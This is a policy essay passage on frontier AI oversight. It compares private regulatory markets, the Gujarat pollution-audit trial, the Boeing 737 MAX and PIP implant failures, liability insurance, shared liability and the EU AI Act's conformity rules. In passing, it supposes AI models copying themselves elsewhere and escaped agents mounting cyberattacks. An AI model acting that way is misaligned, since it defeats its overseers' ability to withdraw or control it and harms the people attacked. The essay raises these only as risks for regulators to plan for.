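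Careful regulators need expensive staff and tools, so they may earn less than careless ones. The government could make up the difference, but *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that one natural way of doing so would ruin the market. Its model adds regulators to the race between safe and unsafe developers that Han and colleagues studied.

The model has 50 regulators, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the payments. Each regulator decides whether to be good or poor. A good one invests in its work and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, but before any government payment it loses 1 unit for each company it oversees. A poor one invests nothing, breaks even and catches no unsafe companies. Each company sees which kind of regulator it has and follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the regulator is good.

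In the paper's main example, unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work and carries a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down to half the safe speed. If a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the paper's formulas imply that under a poor regulator it can expect about 24 units from being safe and 45 from being unsafe. Under a good regulator, it can expect about 44 from being safe and 35 from being unsafe. The company therefore does better by being safe only when the regulator is good.

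Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under "bounty incentives", a regulator gets 1.2 units for every unsafe company it catches. Under "vigilant incentives", it gets 1.2 units for every company it oversees, but must return the money if it lets an unsafe company through. The table gives a regulator's profit per company.

| What the companies do | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
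|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, companies respond to their regulator, as the payoffs above give them reason to. Under the bounty, a good regulator deters every violation, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A poor regulator also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again.

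A bigger bounty doesn't solve this. If it were 100 units, a good regulator would at first earn 59 for each company that was always unsafe. Regulators would quickly invest, the companies would start behaving safely, and the bounties would disappear. In the model's long run, no regulator invests under the bounty system, and companies behave as if there were no regulators.

Vigilant incentives pay the good regulator even when no violations happen. In the bottom row, it makes 0.2 while the poor regulator makes nothing, so doing good work is worthwhile. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of that work, which is 1 here. If poor regulators caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because they would sometimes keep it.

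Vigilant incentives don't work perfectly either. If companies become safe out of habit, as in the top row, a regulator makes 1.2 by doing nothing and only 0.2 by working hard. Some regulators then let their standards slip, and unsafe behaviour returns. In the paper's results, many but not all regulators invest in the cases where a rule is needed.

A government regulator with the same 60 per cent detection rate would deter more unsafe behaviour than a market of private regulators. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market because a government regulator would also slow companies down when the risk was low enough to be worth taking, whereas private regulators would find that work unprofitable and give up. They also find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once accidents do enough harm to outsiders, which presumably weakens the case for preferring private regulators.

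The model also assumes that the government eventually discovers violations that a regulator missed, since otherwise the government could never take its money back. It assigns companies to regulators, so companies can't choose a lenient one. The model is therefore good evidence about how to pay private regulators, but it doesn't show that competition between them would work.

### Shopping for a lenient regulator

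A company that can choose its regulator may choose the one least likely to cause it trouble. Bova and colleagues themselves expect companies to pay more for a regulator that will judge them favourably. Experience with auditors paid by the firms they inspect also gives reason to worry. Clark and Hadfield cite research on Standard & Poor's, a rating agency that damaged its reputation by making errors and then recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

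Clark and Hadfield reply that the rating agencies had hardly any oversight, so they were free to compete by lowering their standards. In a regulatory market, a licence would require regulators to meet a minimum standard, and honest regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheated to win clients. They are more encouraged by a programme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the same private audits of medical device makers. Officials check the auditors' work by watching some of the audits, and an auditor that corrupted one government would still have to satisfy the other four. But when Clark and Hadfield wrote, it was too early to say how well the programme worked.

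Ball's answer is collective punishment. If a lenient regulator's client causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and all of its other clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. It would also be hardest to use when it was most needed, because if most of the big developers had joined the same lenient regulator, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once. A government might well hesitate to do that, as happened with the rating agencies.

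### Judging a regulator on events that almost never happen

A government can compare private regulators by counting car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare to compare them this way. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lax one allows 1 in 100. Over ten years, the good regulator has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90 per cent chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a regulator is good. It would take about 300 years for the lax regulator's chance of a clean record to fall to 5 per cent, and its tests, its staff and the technology would change many times in that period.

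This is the most serious problem for the proposal, because its appeal is that the government can judge results and leave the methods to specialists. In the biological weapons example, Hadfield and Clark answer it by having experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify high confidence. That is sensible, but the government is then judging methods after all, and it needs much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

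Governments could also test the regulators directly. Clark and Hadfield suggest that officials attack the systems a regulator has approved, and Bova and colleagues suggest using the reliability of existing audits to estimate how often regulators catch unsafe behaviour. A government might, for instance, hide 50 known flaws in a set of models and count how many each regulator finds. If one regulator found 30 and another found 5, the government would learn more about them in a few weeks than it would from decades without a catastrophe. But this test only measures how well regulators find flaws that the government already knows about.

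Near misses are more common than catastrophes and could also provide a record for comparing developers or regulators. OpenAI's agents alone caused enough incidents in 2026 to start making such comparisons. But a regulator judged on reported incidents would have a reason to prefer clients who didn't report them. The government would need its own way of finding out about incidents, such as a legal duty for developers to report them and penalties for hiding them.

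### Finding enough competent regulators

Few organisations can examine a frontier model well, and many of their staff come from the companies they would regulate. Hadfield and Clark expect the supply of regulators to grow once the law guarantees them customers. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research could attract bigger donations or become businesses, and new companies could raise money from investors. Ball adds that AI could do much of the work by writing tests and monitoring developers, so a small team could oversee a large company. To keep regulators independent, he suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from regulators' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

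Guaranteed customers would help private regulators, but frontier AI may not have enough of them. By August 2018 the medical device programme had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 manufacturers, or almost 200 for each auditor. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Clark and Hadfield accept that two or three developers could not support a competitive market, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Regulatory markets therefore suit the thousands of businesses that build products on AI models better than the few companies that train the most powerful models.

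Competition also requires that clients can switch regulators. Since 2007 England and Wales have had a system much like a regulatory market for lawyers, in which a public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers. There were nine of these bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but they had changed their methods very little. Each regulated a particular profession, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have had to retrain.

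Clark and Hadfield would make it easier for AI companies to switch regulators by requiring a regulator to hand over its test results when a client leaves. But much of what an embedded evaluator learns about a developer is hard to hand over. The better a regulator knows its client, the harder the regulator is to replace, which weakens both the client's threat to leave and the government's threat to revoke the licence.

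## Who chooses and pays the certifier: pollution audits, aircraft, breast implants and insurance

The proposals from Clark and Hadfield, Ball, and Fathom would all let a developer choose its private regulator and pay the fees. The best evidence on how this affects an inspector's honesty comes from a randomised trial among factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

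### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The written rules were strict. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

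But factories shopped for auditors. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, while plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At such prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers checked the auditors' reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors put 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. A reading just below the limit let the client pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 per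 cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit.

### Four changes and their effects

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them under a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
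2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

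Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors. But auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, when the true figure was 14 per cent.

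The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts.

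The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to gain from improving. But the regulator did impose those penalties, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the plants. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on them, and they might have achieved nothing in a state where the regulator never punished anybody.

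Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that each one needs the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the fourth change, pay for accuracy, began. This is some separate evidence for that change, but it is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise the timing. Paying for accuracy also avoids the fault that Bova and colleagues found in bounties, since an auditor earns as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for catching a dirty one.

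### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer. Boeing employees made many of the decisions about the 737 MAX. About 1,500 of them worked on the FAA's behalf, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. A commentary in Fortune (2026) nonetheless contrasts AI with aviation, where it says Boeing would not be the only one to decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly.

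The MAX had a new flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the inspector general of the US transportation department later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS's importance, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided on training, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

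The FAA had the legal power to keep the MAX from carrying passengers, but it lacked the staff and information to know when to refuse approval. The Boeing employees who worked on its behalf had much better access to that information, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, which a committee of the House of Representatives later published, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and makes it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

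The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so it had a very strong financial reason to prevent them. But it had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault within about four seconds. A company that believes an accident is very unlikely won't spend much to prevent it, however expensive the accident would be.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

In the European Union, a breast implant needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state authorises to check products against the law. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, in 1997. PIP later filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

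TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors didn't test finished implants or check the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had the implants.

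Unlike the FAA, TÜV Rheinland had enough staff to do the job. It could also have arrived unannounced, asked for the records and withdrawn the certificate. But it had no strong reason to use these powers against a paying client that could switch to another notified body, and nobody rechecked its work. The law didn't clearly require it to do more either. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine records, although it had to act if it saw evidence that something was wrong.

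TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. A determined fraudster can fool an honest inspector, but advance notice of inspections makes this much easier. PIP went bankrupt, so women with its implants sued the certifier, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The threat of such lawsuits might make a certifier more careful, but here it was too uncertain and came too late. Europe now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to medical device manufacturers.

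### How much of this applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured well-understood pollutants in hundreds of similar factories, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers, no settled tests and products that change every few months.

| What Gujarat did | The difficulty with frontier AI | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors at random | Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they have different specialities | A public body picks the assessor, and the developer can object only to a conflict of interest |
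| Paid them from a central fund | If a few companies provide all the money, each can threaten to withdraw | A compulsory levy |
| Repeated some of the readings | Two competent teams can reach different results | A second team repeats part of the work on a saved copy of the same model |
| Paid for accuracy | Nobody knows the true level of danger | Pay depends partly on finding flaws that officials have planted |

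The lack of settled tests is probably the biggest difficulty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model's behavior outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, says that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that having several agents work together adds more sources of error. When two auditors disagree about whether a model could help to build a weapon, one may simply have found a better way of prompting it, whereas a disagreement about soot probably means that one of them is wrong.

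Test results are easier to recheck for an AI model than for a factory, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, while a second team can test exactly the same version of a model months later. The team can't recheck a company's working habits, such as how staff respond to an alarm, in the same way. Those habits mattered most in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

The shortage of qualified assessors would also affect the re-checking. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Gujarat, by contrast, could use engineering colleges for re-checking that had never competed for the auditors' clients.

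### The conflict of interest in the current AI schemes

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the same weakness as Gujarat's old system. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than an audit fee if it upsets Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. That rule would exclude Accenture, but it would not stop developers from choosing and paying their assessors.

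Non-profits that pay for their own work, as METR does, take no fee from the developer, but they still need its permission to carry out an assessment and its goodwill to be invited back. OpenAI also chose all four of its assessors. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. This protection is useful, but an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient in ways a redaction rule can't prevent, such as not asking an awkward question.

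Another objection is that an honest assessor may be unable to change anything. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. The Gujarat trial supports her view, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those at risk of serious penalties.

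In a September 2026 paper, Bogen and colleagues at CDT warn about regulatory capture, in which a regulator or certifier comes to serve the companies it oversees, and about "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow and small competitors can't. Such rules protect the companies they were meant to restrain. Bogen and colleagues also note that the industry's own proposals deal mostly with catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. An auditor that only tests whether a model helps with bioweapons will not notice that it discriminates against job applicants. Ordinary harms also produce far more evidence than catastrophes, so leaving them out makes it harder to judge an auditor's work.

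Some supporters of private verification have conceded that competition has limits. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), writes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that participation should not be optional where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one. It leaves open whether there should be only one IVO. A single compulsory IVO would stop developers from shopping for lenient assessors. But it would also have no competitors, so government supervision would have to ensure that it did its job well, much as with an ordinary regulator.

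A fund could separate payment from the choice of assessor without creating a monopoly. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, an independent non-profit would hold the money in a fund that selects and pays the assessors. This is close to Gujarat's first two changes, but it would still need the third, because an assessor whose fee is guaranteed and whose work nobody checks can save money by doing very little.

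### Putting the assessor's own money at risk

Insurance is another way to make an assessor careful, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay for the damage, whereas a certifier that does so may lose its reputation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, objects that most IVO proposals would let developers choose and pay their own certifiers. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead.

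A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but a lenient insurer would be risking its own capital. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage and thinks the chance of an accident that costs at least that much is 2 per cent a year. It must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If a safety measure would halve the chance, the insurer can offer a $10 million discount, and the developer gains if the measure costs less than that. The insurer could also refuse cover until the developer fixed a particular problem. If the law forbade uninsured training or release, this refusal would work like a regulator's veto.

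Steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century, offer a good precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured and required repairs. It had many similar boilers to learn from, and no single explosion could ruin it.

Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors on the 2019 paper about cooperation, now runs an institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he predicts that insurers will demand audits before they cover AI developers or businesses that rely heavily on AI, and says that "insurance moves fast". The AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in insurers demanding audits, helps fund his institute.

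Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had no way to verify customers' security that would have let them reduce the risk as well as price it. With AI, insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether the safeguards it describes exist. The most dangerous customers may therefore be the keenest to buy, and any customer may become less careful once insured. This suggests that insurance would need independent audits and could not replace them.

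PIP is another warning, because its liability insurer had money at stake and still failed to discover the industrial silicone. The policy also covered only operations carried out in France, so most of the women who had the implants could not claim on it.

### Why a bill for the damage may come too late

Boeing's misplaced confidence illustrates a general problem with making companies pay for accidents afterwards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that full liability can fail simply because a developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, even if it could pay every claim.

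A Pigouvian tax charges a company an amount equal to the harm it does to others. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the government can levy this tax on the damage that actually occurs. If everyone agrees about the risk, the tax works perfectly, because the developer counts society's losses as its own. If they disagree, the penalty is still correct, but the developer weighs it using the wrong probability of harm.

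| | Society's estimate | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing the model | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that it causes damage of 2,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Expected damage | 200 | 20 |
| Expected result of release | Loss of 100 | Gain of 80 |

The developer here expects to pay 20 in damages and releases the model, even though it accepts that it must pay the full 2,000 if the model causes harm. Raising the penalty to ten times the damage would prevent the release, but the government would need to know how optimistic the developer was to choose the right multiple, and few companies could pay such a penalty.

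The government could instead use its own estimate to charge the developer 200 in advance, which would stop this release. But developers also decide how widely to test a model on real users, and Guerreiro and colleagues find that an optimistic developer tests too much. Because it expects good news, it values the test highly and gives little weight to the harm to the people in it. A tax that corrected for this would have to depend on each developer's private beliefs. Developers would then pretend to be more pessimistic than they were, because pessimists would pay less.

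Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator control the release directly, in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model to everyone or only to a limited number of test users. After the test, it either approves the model or orders the developer to withdraw it. A bigger test is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it. If 10,000 users were enough to guarantee an answer, for instance, a test on 2,500 might give an answer half the time. In the paper's model, this policy achieves the best result for society because the developer's optimism no longer affects the decision.

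The model has a single developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. It also assumes that the regulator can reverse a release with no lasting effects, which would not be true if an AI model had copied itself elsewhere or published instructions for a weapon. The analysis takes society's beliefs as the standard. If the developer in the example were right about the 1 per cent, the regulator would be blocking a model worth 80.

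Mandatory insurance could have some of the same effect as the upfront charge, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the developer's. In the example, an insurer that shared society's estimate would charge at least 200 to cover the full 2,000, and the developer would give up the release. The developer could look for a more optimistic insurer, but that insurer would have to risk its own money on its estimate.

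A cap on cover undoes much of this. If the law required cover for only the first 500 of damage, the same insurer could charge 50. The developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will have to pay the other 1,500, so it would expect to pay 15 towards it. Its total expected cost would be 65, and it would release the model.

### Losses that nobody can price or pay for

Any real policy would have a cap, and Trout put the commercial limit at about $20 billion per company. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI-assisted pandemic of that size would cost 800 times the commercial limit, and an insurer that promised to cover it would itself be unable to pay.

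Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. If the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, the break-even premium is $20 million a year, and if it is 1 in 100, $200 million. As with private regulators, years without an accident would hardly show which estimate was right. Competition might then favour the most optimistic insurer, whose managers could collect good bonuses for a decade before anyone discovered the mistake. Insurers also prefer independent risks, but a single flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

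Many insurers are avoiding the risk for now. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced forms for excluding AI. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such deals are still rare. A law could require developers to buy insurance, but it can't easily force insurers to sell it. If no insurer would, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier development, and a government would probably lower the required amount of cover until an insurer was willing to offer it.

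Something similar happened with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the whole cost of a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without a cap on their liability. In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set that cap and required operators to buy the private insurance that was available. Today an operator must carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators contribute up to about $160 million for each of their reactors, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

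In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, roughly twelve times the American limit. The American scheme would pay many victims quickly, but it can't make an operator take full account of a disaster that large. The United States therefore also has a public regulator that licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can shut them down. For frontier AI, insurance looks most useful for accidents costing up to a few billion dollars, such as a serious cyberattack by escaped agents. Larger dangers would still require an authority that can refuse permission in advance.

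### Making rivals share the bill

The nuclear industry's common fund resembles Friedman's proposal for frontier AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman took the idea from American state funds in which solvent insurers pay the claims of insurers that fail. He hopes developers would then watch one another and share safety tools that they currently have little reason to give away.

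For example, suppose a catastrophe costs $300 billion, the developer responsible can pay $50 billion, and a rival must pay one fifth of the remaining $250 billion, which is $50 billion. If the rival gave away a safety tool that cut the chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save $50 million on average. Today, the rival would benefit only from the lower risk of damage to the whole industry's reputation.

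A developer might take more risks if it knew that others would share the cost. The simplest protection is to make it spend everything it has before anyone else pays. Friedman is wary of always requiring this, because bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or put a company's staff and technology in the hands of a more reckless owner. He considers having the others start paying sooner and requiring the developer to repay them over time. But in the example, if the others started paying after the first $10 billion and were never repaid, the responsible developer's own loss would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion, which would greatly weaken its incentive to avoid risks.

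Friedman would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Using audit results instead would reward care, but billions of dollars in developers' payments would then depend on an auditor's opinion, and it would matter even more who chose the auditor.

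To monitor one another, developers would also need access to each other's internal information. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting safety agreements from competition law. Even with an exemption, developers would resist showing rivals their most valuable secrets, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Friedman acknowledges that the whole scheme could begin only after a court had found a developer liable.

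The nuclear record gives his theory only modest support. American operators have shared liability since 1975, but they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect one another's plants, only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In those years each operator risked only $5 million per reactor under the liability scheme, so a larger sum might have led them to act sooner. The accident also showed them that one operator's mistake could turn the public and the regulator against every reactor in the country.

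## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets a public authority investigate frontier developers, fine them and take their models off the market, but it doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is the world's broadest set of compulsory AI rules. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to any company that puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the company is based.

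The Act has two main sets of rules. One covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, and requires a conformity assessment before sale. The other covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Certifiers have a formal role only under the high-risk rules, and most companies covered by those rules assess themselves.

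### How a high-risk system reaches the market

The Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to complete five steps.

1. Work out whether the system is high-risk. The Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, policing and biometrics (for example, recognising faces). AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices.
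2. Meet the requirements. The provider must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight, make the system accurate and secure, and document all of this.
3. Carry out the conformity assessment or have a notified body do it.
4. Sign a declaration that the system complies, attach the CE mark that European products carry and, for most of the listed uses, register the system in a public database.
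5. Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

Who does the third step depends on the use, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* and the amendments of July 2026.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Any listed use except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
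| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A company that sells hiring software will therefore assess itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure. The provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as documented. This does little about information asymmetry, because a buyer still has to rely on the seller's claims. But the seller has signed a declaration that an authority can check later, which makes lying riskier. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, can also extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new act of parliament. It has to consider how well self-assessment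 is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

When a notified body must assess a biometric system, the provider can normally choose which one and pays for the assessment. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's breast implants under the same arrangement. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

The July 2026 amendments add another exception. The European AI Office, a part of the Commission, is now responsible for the outside assessment of some systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and of systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can end the assignment immediately if the work is poor. The provider still pays the notified body directly. The arrangement resembles the Gujarat reform in which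 factories could no longer pick their auditors, but lacks its central fund and repeated measurements. It will apply to few systems, because most high-risk uses don't need an outside assessment.

### What a certificate covers and when it lapses

A notified body examines the provider's quality management and the technical documentation for a particular system. Its certificate doesn't cover the provider's other products or every use of the general-purpose model inside the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the listed uses. The notified body can renew it, and can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements.

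An AI system can change a lot in four years. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters what the system is for. If a face-recognition system retrains itself every month within limits that the provider documented at the start, its certificate remains valid. But replacing the model inside with one that makes different kinds of error would probably require a new assessment.

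Allowing for planned changes is a sensible way to keep a certificate useful while a system improves. It works less well when the system runs on another company's model, because the system's provider can't document in advance how, for example, OpenAI's next model will behave.

### The standards that didn't arrive

To keep the rules current, the Act leaves technical details to official standards, which engineers can in principle update without amending the law. For instance, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but leaves the methods for measuring and documenting it to the standards. Authorities presume that a company that follows the standards complies with the requirements those standards cover.

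The Commission asked Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they took much longer than planned.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| May 2023 | It formally requests the standards |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 30 April 2025 | The deadline for the standards passes |
| October 2025 | The first draft standard, on quality management, goes out for public comment; CEN and CENELEC adopt faster procedures to finish the main ones by late 2026 |
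| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the rules for listed uses |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products, originally 2 August 2027 |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will cause the same problem if the standards are late again.

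Late standards also create more work for notified bodies. Without official standards for biometric systems, every provider of such a system has to use a notified body, and Europe was also short of notified bodies. The amending law lets notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, if earlier checks have covered the bodies' competence and independence. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

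Systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold, so a provider that sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. This gives providers a reason to rush products out before December 2027 and then avoid improving them.

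### What developers of general-purpose models must do

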